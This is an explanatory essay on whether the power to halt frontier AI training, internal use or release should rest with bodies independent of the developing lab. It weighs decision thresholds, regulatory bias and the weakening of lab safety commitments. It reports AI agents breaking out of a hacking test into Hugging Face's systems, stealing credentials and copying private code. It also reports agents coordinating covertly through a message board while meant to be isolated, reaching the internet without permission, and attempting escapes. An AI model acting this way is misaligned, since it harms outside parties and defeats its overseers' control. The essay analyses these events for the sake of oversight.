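# Should the power to halt AI development be independent of the developing lab?

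## What it means to hold the power to stop, and to be independent

A small number of companies, known as labs, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each lab can stop training a model, keep its own staff from using it or withhold its release, and mostly decides alone whether to do so. The debate over halting AI development is largely about whether someone the lab does not control should also be able to make that decision. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. A stop authority is a person or body whose order to halt training, internal use or release the lab must obey. An outside body is a stop authority that the lab does not appoint, pay or dismiss.

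Suppose a test result during a training run alarms some of the staff. Others think the test was flawed, or that the safeguards will hold. Someone has to decide whether the run continues.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the level of hacking ability it classes as Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for deployment, and a hold on the largest planned run while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI also slowed down because a few weeks earlier its AI agents, models that act by themselves through software tools, had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits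 Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some internal work around Astra to put stricter safeguards in place. OpenAI presented all of these measures as its own decisions.

### The stages at which a halt can fall

The effect of a halt depends on the stage a model has reached. During training, the lab uses a very large number of specialised chips to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Labs save copies of the weights along the way, so a halt at this stage mostly delays the work and leaves chips idle. Testing overlaps with training. Staff probe the model for dangerous abilities, often by giving it tools and letting it act. Next comes internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Release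 then makes the model available to customers or the public. A halt after release takes the model away from people who have come to rely on it, as when Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after a US government order. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can take back the copies.

Labs group their safeguards slightly differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's under research, internal deployment and external deployment.

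A power only to block release would not have helped against the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were still being tested. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, with 700 taking part in the attack. Hugging Face's own defences ended the attack before anyone there knew whose agents they were. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the next stage, internal use. Staff encountered unwanted behaviour in a new model that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company suspended access until it had built better safeguards.

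Stix and colleagues expect this gap to grow. A model that can do AI research is very valuable to a lab that keeps it to itself, so some of the strongest systems may stay internal for as long as they are in use. The gap depends partly on how one reads the law. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

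*The Closing Window* (2026) argues for acting even earlier. It considers an agreement under which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and check one another's compliance. Once a dangerous model exists, somebody has to monitor even the small clusters of chips that could run it, so never training the model is far easier. The labs have conceded some of this. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, regardless of deployment plans. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and says a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for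 a stated use.

But an earlier halt has less evidence behind it. Whoever decides during training won't know about any failures that tests miss and only internal use reveals. An early halt also restricts research, which some proposals deliberately avoid. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends legally protected vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI, but not over inquiry or publication. Limiting vetoes to transfer and deployment makes sense for the harms the paper addresses, chiefly military and abusive uses, which mostly begin when somebody hands the technology over. It makes much less sense for a model that can break out of its own test, because that model could cause harm before it is transferred or deployed.

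### Advice, delay, veto and order

People use the word "stop" for several different powers. One is the power to advise that work should halt while someone else makes the decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had this role under the 2025 framework, since the company's leadership could reject its recommendations. Advice can still influence a decision. Perez records that OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's request. OpenAI complied under protest, and the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

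A power of delay pauses work for a limited time, after which the work resumes unless someone with more authority intervenes. It suits alarms that people can check quickly. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, the most serious type of alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The announcement does not specify who could overrule those teams or how long their pause would last.

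A veto is the power to refuse consent, so it works only when the lab has to ask for consent. Someone with a veto over the start of training runs can prevent a run from beginning, but can't use that veto to stop the run if an alarming result appears six weeks in. Stopping it then requires the power to order a halt to work already under way. That power is harder to use, because its holder must know that the work is going on, recognise the danger without waiting for the lab to request approval, and be able to get the order carried out. Perez found in October 2026 that no frontier developer's safety framework provides for halting a model already running. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes close, but the company had not yet written it into its framework when it announced the rule.

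Only a veto or an order carries full authority to stop development. A delay stops it temporarily, which may be all a first responder needs.

### Control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for control of an AI system. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision to proceed, and prevent or interrupt the action while there is still time to change the outcome. They must also be held accountable if they fail to act when they should have, a condition people tend to leave out. By this definition, someone who could halt a run but faces no consequences for staying silent is not in control of it.

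The same paper separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an order to halt has no effect if the system can't be stopped. But a system can have working technical controls even if nobody is in a position to give that order.

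OpenAI's recent record shows that a lab can be able to halt a model quickly and still be slow to decide to do so. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself goes down. This technical control looks strong, but the decision to intervene can take 30 minutes under the alert rule. Before the Hugging Face incident, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI has since rebuilt its monitoring, so that two-month delay may not recur.

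To distinguish real control from a description of it, they ask for a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under observation. This is a sensible test, though three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review and so have an interest in demand for it. Their definition does not settle whether whoever holds the power to stop should be inside or outside the lab. An internal safety team could meet every condition except, perhaps, independence.

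### The parts of independence

Independence also has several parts, and a body can have some without the others. NASA distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence for the teams that check its safety-critical software. An observer can ask five separate questions about how independent a stop authority is from the lab it oversees.

- Who appoints the holder? A lab that chooses its own overseer can choose a mild one, and need never put any pressure on that person afterwards.
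- Who pays? The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and Andersen signed its books. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pooled fund, to which all participating labs contribute and which an independent body administers, so that no lab pays its own examiners.
- Who can dismiss the holder? A contract that the lab can end is a standing threat, even if nobody ever mentions it.
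- Who controls the information? In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a statement that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That is a good result on this one question. It gave METR no power to halt anything.
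- Who can reverse the order? If the chief executive can lift a halt the next morning, the holder had a power of delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues want emergency stops to be brief unless the independent body prolongs them. The lab could appeal quickly, and anyone who overrode a stop would have their name and reason published.

No overseer will be fully independent of the lab. An overseer needs the lab's cooperation to see anything, and it needs expertise that is rare among people who have never worked for a lab and never will. The same authors accept this, and aim to reduce the dependence and make it visible.

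All five questions concern independence from the lab, not from government or rival labs. A regulator that is independent of the lab may still take instructions from a minister, who may want the lab's models for the state's own work or want the lab punished for reasons unrelated to safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

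Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. A similar association of AI labs would be independent of any single lab, but its members would profit whenever it halted a competitor, and they might also agree to halt nobody. A pooled fund has a mild form of the same weakness, because examiners paid from it would still depend on the labs as a group.

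The possible holders differ along all of these lines.

| Possible holder | Who appoints and pays | Free of the lab? | Free of government? | Free of rival labs? | Example or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The lab | No | Yes | Yes | OpenAI staff who answer alerts |
| Board committee | The lab's board | Of its managers, at most | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
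| Contracted outsider | Its own organisation; funding varies | Partly: the lab grants access | Usually | Usually | METR (access, no stop authority) |
| Industry body | Member labs jointly | Of any one lab | Yes | No | New York clearing house |
| Regulator | The state, sometimes through a levy | Yes, except for information | Depends on its statute | Usually | Bank supervisors |
| Minister | The head of government; the state pays | Yes, unless the state relies on its models | No | Usually | US order of June 2026 |
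| International body | Member states jointly | Yes, except for information | Of any one state | Usually | Treaty regime in *The Closing Window* |

In theory, an international body is the best holder of the power to halt AI development, but none has that power today. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues had found no lab that described who outside the company could stop anything.

### Two ways to get it wrong

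Whoever holds the power to stop can make a missed stop, which lets work continue that should have been halted, or a wrongful stop, which halts work that should have continued. Perez illustrates both with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes people walked past without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and a sudden halt can throw riders off their feet.

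With AI, a missed stop might mean another break-in, or something much worse. A wrongful stop wastes expensive computing time, keeps a useful model from people it would have helped, and may let a less careful competitor take the lead.

Missed stops are much easier to count than needless ones. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, which two language models had coded independently, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. This suggests that stops are rare when things go wrong. It doesn't show how often people halt harmless systems, because a database of harms omits projects that somebody cancelled needlessly. The 80 percent also includes some cases where nobody had the technical means to intervene, so it is not a count of missed stops.

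An independent holder can make either error. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. It used many of them but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, never the strongest powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

More evidence can reduce both errors. Given the same evidence, a holder who halts more readily will miss fewer dangers but interrupt more harmless work. Each decision-maker therefore has a stop threshold, the probability of serious harm above which they would halt. Two people can read the same test result, agree that the chance of disaster is 2 percent, and still disagree about whether the run should continue.

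## How the lab's interests and an outside body's interests bias the decision

Stop thresholds differ because decision-makers stand to gain and lose different amounts. A small model makes this precise. Suppose that continuing a training run brings the decision-maker a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it ends in disaster. The probability of disaster is p, and stopping brings neither gain nor loss. On average, continuing is worth (1 − p)G − pL. This falls below zero, which makes halting the better choice, when

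p > G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the stop threshold, which depends only on how large the loss is compared with the gain. Someone who could lose nine times what they could gain halts when the probability of the loss is above 10 percent, whether the stakes are a week's wages or a trillion dollars.

An invented example shows how far apart the thresholds can be. A lab gains 10 if its new model succeeds and loses the 40 it owns if the model causes a disaster. Bankruptcy caps its loss at 40, however much damage the model does, so the lab halts when the probability of disaster is above 10/50, or 20 percent. Society gains 30 from a success, because customers and many others also benefit, but loses 2,970 in a disaster, so it should halt above 30/3,000, or 1 percent. An official making the decision gains only 1 if the model works, because few people thank the official, and loses 999 in a disaster,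 because everyone blames the official. The official therefore halts above 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent.

| Probability of disaster | Lab | Society | Official | Who gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Nobody |
| 0.5% | Continue | Continue | Halt | The official (wrongful stop) |
| 5% | Continue | Halt | Halt | The lab (missed stop) |
| 30% | Halt | Halt | Halt | Nobody |

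If society's threshold is the right one, the lab fails to halt projects with risks between 1 and 20 percent, and the official wrongly halts those with risks between 0.1 and 1 percent. Individually, the lab's errors are worse. Society loses 120 on average when a project continues at a risk of 5 percent, and forgoes 15 when one is halted at 0.5 percent. But projects at 0.5 percent may be far more common than projects at 5 percent, and if they are more than eight times as common, the official does more harm than the lab.

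Both biases arise because the decision-maker's share of society's gain differs from its share of society's loss. The lab would receive a third of the gain but bear little more than 1 percent of the loss. The official would receive 3 percent of the gain and bear about a third of the loss. A decision-maker whose two shares were equal would have the same threshold as society, even if the shares were tiny.

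Halting can also have its own cost to the decision-maker, C, such as the expense of idle chips, which raises the threshold to (G + C) / (G + L). A cost of 5 would raise the lab's threshold from 20 to 30 percent. If the lab earned something by halting, C would be negative and the threshold would fall.

### What raises the lab's threshold

Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the lab. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the tests. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors. The omission is understandable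 because a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it means that Anthropic's most detailed account of what could go wrong deals mainly with the investors' part of L.

The law limits how much a lab and its shareholders pay for the harm the lab causes. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out that a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care and takes on too much risky activity. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found this effect in industrial pollution. After a US Supreme Court decision strengthened some parent companies' protection against paying for their subsidiaries' clean-ups, those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because they invested less in pollution control.

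Heavier damages don't help once a lab's loss has reached the cap. In the example, a court award of 400 and one of 4,000 both cost the lab 40. Compulsory insurance could make the lab bear some of the loss above the cap, since the insurer would charge more for riskier work. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning from the prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry.

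Equity gives the people making the decision a personal stake in continuing, because staff who hold shares gain when a model succeeds. Anthropic tried to give some of the power to people without that stake. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust can't prevail against people who have a financial stake in the decision.

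Commitments to investors and suppliers affect the decision mostly through C. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. To the extent that a lab must pay for chips it isn't using, a long halt could threaten the company itself. Even a milder precaution, OpenAI's new monitoring, adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

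A stock market listing gives a lab another reason to avoid announcing that its main product may be too dangerous to finish. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, at the core of the business plan. Investors who bought shares on that basis would have some reason to feel misled if that work stopped.

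### What lowers it again

A lab's share price does not always fall when it delays development. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7 percent at the opening, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This was only one morning's trading, and the delay was short. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated all weekend, and they may have led investors to buy. Still, anyone who assumes that C is always large and positive has to explain the rise.

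A lab's reputation also affects hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. Amodei runs Anthropic and is describing his own strategy, so his account is weak evidence of the effect's size, but the mechanism is plausible because labs compete for a small number of researchers. Researchers can also put pressure on a lab by threatening to leave, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. But each researcher can leave only once, and after the most cautious have gone, those who remain will on average accept more risk.

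Legal penalties so far add little to L. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. Lawsuits by victims could cost a lab far more and even bankrupt it.

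A company can also change what its directors are allowed to weigh. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. In principle, the directors would then weigh society's G and L instead of the lab's. Not For Private Gain questions whether they are well placed to do so. All but one of the directors of the nonprofit that oversees the company also sit on the company's board, and the two newest run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

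The best reason to think the example exaggerates is that the people who run labs would suffer in a catastrophe too. Bankruptcy does not limit the loss of one's own life and family, so an executive who takes extinction seriously may be quite willing to halt. Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, though that figure is for the technology as a whole and does not show what risk Amodei would accept in a single training run. Fear for oneself and one's family gives less protection against disasters that are large but survivable, such as an attack on another country's hospitals. An executive may also believe that a rival would build the same system anyway, so halting would seem to remove little of the danger.

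### What biases an outside body

An official with the power to halt a lab may be biased by a different interest, avoiding blame. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Drug approval is the standard example. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that Congress had often investigated the approval of a drug but never a failure to approve one.

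Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how patients were affected by a 1962 law that required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the law passed, and Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Drug discovery was also slowing in other countries, so the law probably did not cause the whole drop.

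Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, came closer to calculating a stop threshold. By convention, a drug trial is strict enough if a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. They calculated the best limit for each disease by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the conventional limit. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than the convention. A single limit for every disease was therefore much too strict for the most desperate patients and a little too lax for some others. An AI regulator that applied one rule to every model could also be too strict with some models and too lax with others.

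The comparison with drugs probably overstates how cautious an AI regulator would be. A halted lab knows what it has lost, and has lawyers, customers and perhaps public shareholders to complain on its behalf. Such pressure affects even the FDA. Carpenter (2002), in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, found that the agency reviewed a drug faster when the disease had wealthy patient organisations or more press coverage. This pressure raises an official's G and may bring the threshold closer to society's, but it can also push the threshold well past society's, which would be regulatory capture.

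Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Some of the best measurements come from banking, because federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining the same banks. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare how the two groups apply identical rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

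The study found no evidence that state supervisors were hoping to work at the banks. Their leniency came partly from giving more weight to the local economy. So a regulator can become lenient without corruption, because it cares about the jobs and growth that the industry provides. National governments have similar reasons to be lenient with AI labs. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

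Money can have the same effect. Since 1992, fees from drug companies have paid for part of the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs. The regulator best known for excessive caution thus seems to have approved some drugs too quickly when its funding came with deadlines. A body with the power to halt AI development would need protection from similar bargains if it depended on fees from labs.

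An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an inspector. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance became much rarer, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so the central pool accounts for only part of the improvement, but the result is encouraging for proposals to pay AI examiners from a common fund.

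Political pressure is the hardest bias to correct because it need not depend on risk. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal district court found the government's actions retaliatory, but in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about what the government would buy, not whether Anthropic could train models. A minister with the power to halt a lab's work could use it in a similar dispute, and better estimates of p would not prevent that.

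### Promises to stop

A lab might try to correct its own bias by promising in advance to halt at a lower threshold. But the best plan today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain and says it will build no dams there. People build anyway because they can foresee that the government will want to protect them once the houses are there.

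Suppose the lab in the example promises, while its models are harmless, to halt if a model's risk exceeds 1 percent. The promise requires no sacrifice at that point and earns the trust of recruits and legislators. Later a model arrives with a 5 percent risk. Continuing is worth 7.5 to the lab (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40), and it has already had much of the benefit of being trusted. Even if the promise was sincere, the lab will rewrite it unless it would lose more than 7.5 by doing so.

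Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to higher levels of capability. Under the original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The October 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The March 2025 version already included a way out, a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another lab passed, or came close to passing, a capability threshold without those safeguards (Ayobami, 2025, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety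 Frameworks*).

In May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated the third of its safeguard levels, it narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic 2026, list of revisions). The company called the revision minor and did not change the pausing clause. But that clause depended on the standard, so weakening the standard made a pause less likely.

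Anthropic dropped the old commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now promised to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic had such a model, or soon would, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close. It would then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. This promise lapsed if Anthropic stopped believing that it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model could already make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic had to catch up. Neither promise applied when a careless rival was close behind, which is when halting would hurt Anthropic most.

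Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. If careful developers paused alone, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its announcement, Anthropic added that tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

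Some of this is ordinary learning, since Anthropic had found that its thresholds were vague, and a badly written rule should be revised. But the timing fits time inconsistency better, because Anthropic withdrew its promise when keeping it was about to become burdensome. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one lab paused while others carried on, had not yet arisen.

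People had relied on Anthropic's policy by the time it changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. A critic in the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the policy bound the company in this way. If that account is accurate, the promise had helped Anthropic answer its critics for years before the company had to give anything up to keep it. Other labs may lose credibility too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now think no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

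Not all later revisions loosened the policy. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which permits a pause but does not commit the company to one. Version 3.2, later that month, gave Anthropic's trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for a stop to further development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI left that promise in place but wrote a weaker document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. Its corresponding rule is that a model with too much remaining risk "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". Not For Private Gain points out that this document omits the duty to stop development. OpenAI says the new document sets out how the company meets its legal obligations,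 while the older one covers practices that go further. That is a fair explanation, but it means California's penalties apply to the weaker document.

OpenAI had to act on its older promise within months. It paused in August, as the promise suggested it should, before it was sure that Astra met the threshold, which counts in its favour. It then decided for itself what would be enough to restart its largest training run, and did so on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The framework was meant to specify the safeguards for such a model before one existed. Not For Private Gain found in September that the framework still did not specify them and that OpenAI was improvising.

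Most labs' commitments are so weak that they could avoid a pause without rewriting them. Stelling and colleagues assessed the published frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Some commitments had also weakened over time without clear justification. The assessment covers only what companies wrote, so a lab could behave better or worse than its score.

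Anthropic thinks the remedy probably lies outside the labs. In version 3.0 of its policy, it recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour this arrangement, because it would also bind the company's rivals. A lab could not rewrite a rule that someone else controlled, but a legislature could rewrite its own, and would face the same temptation to do so if a halt threatened growth or a lead over another country. It would have to change the law in public, though, whereas Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the trust.

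## How stop powers inside the labs have been used

A lab's own executives, directors and staff decide whether to keep its promises. OpenAI has the most detailed public record of such decisions, mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in and the investigations that followed. It has also given one group of directors explicit power to block a release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that develops OpenAI's models. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can demand measures to reduce a model's risks, including a halt to its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's present powers rest on commitments that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained in October 2025, before they let OpenAI restructure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes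 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these commitments.

The commitments mention halting a release but not a training run. A demand for risk-reducing measures might include halting training, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract behind the committee's right of approval nor its interpretation of "safety and security". The omission of training runs matters because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

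In November 2025 the committee had four members, according to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Kolter, the chair and a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, sat only on the nonprofit's board, but he could attend all of the company's board meetings and received the same information as its directors. The other three members, including a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee the year before.

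A committee member who votes to delay a release is usually also a director of the company that would lose revenue from the delay. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second nonprofit director, in addition to Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026, with about a month left, that OpenAI had not designated one. The two directors who joined in July sit on both boards.

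Kolter at first declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release. In May 2026 he testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. He said the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had slowed a release. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best available evidence that a body inside a lab has used a stop power, but it is limited. It comes from the committee's own chair, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, why or for how long. OpenAI may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

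The committee may also struggle to find things out for itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The company has to provide staff and resources free of charge, but the agreement covering this is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and may be too quick to treat missing information as a bad sign. The committee could be borrowing capable people from the company, but those people would then be helping to oversee their own managers.

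### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, executives make the decision. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final say on whether safeguards were adequate to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The 2026 revisions kept that decision inside the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power than OpenAI's committee, which can block a particular model. The trust can mainly ask for outside reviews and change who sits on the board that supervises the executives, which would be a slow way to deal with an alarming result in the middle of a training run. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust, a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

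In August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic publicly decided not to. It published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Staff had given them internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

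Anthropic took other precautions instead. It built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task, cut off most outbound internet traffic, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards, according to Fortune (2026). This may have been the right decision, and publishing the report let outsiders examine the reasoning. But Anthropic both wrote the safety argument and decided that it was good enough. By the end of November, the company had changed course and postponed training its next model.

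Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no trust or nonprofit above it. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils decide how to respond to dangerous capabilities. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Google's management can presumably overrule any halt DeepMind orders.

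### The decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in developed from months of unwanted behaviour by OpenAI's agents, and staff had several chances to stop it. Readers can follow their decisions almost day by day in the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to be isolated left each other notes. The team also saw agents access the internet without permission, and training and testing continued.

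On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The staff on call traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability. They understood much of what was happening, including that the agents had a message board and were using the same server to move through the network. They advised that stopping the test was not required. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is stronger, saying the staff "determined" this. If they only advised it, someone more senior should have made the decision, but OpenAI's account of that day mentions nobody else.

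The advice made more sense at the time than it does now. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so some hacking was to be expected, and the activity may have seemed confined to OpenAI's own systems.

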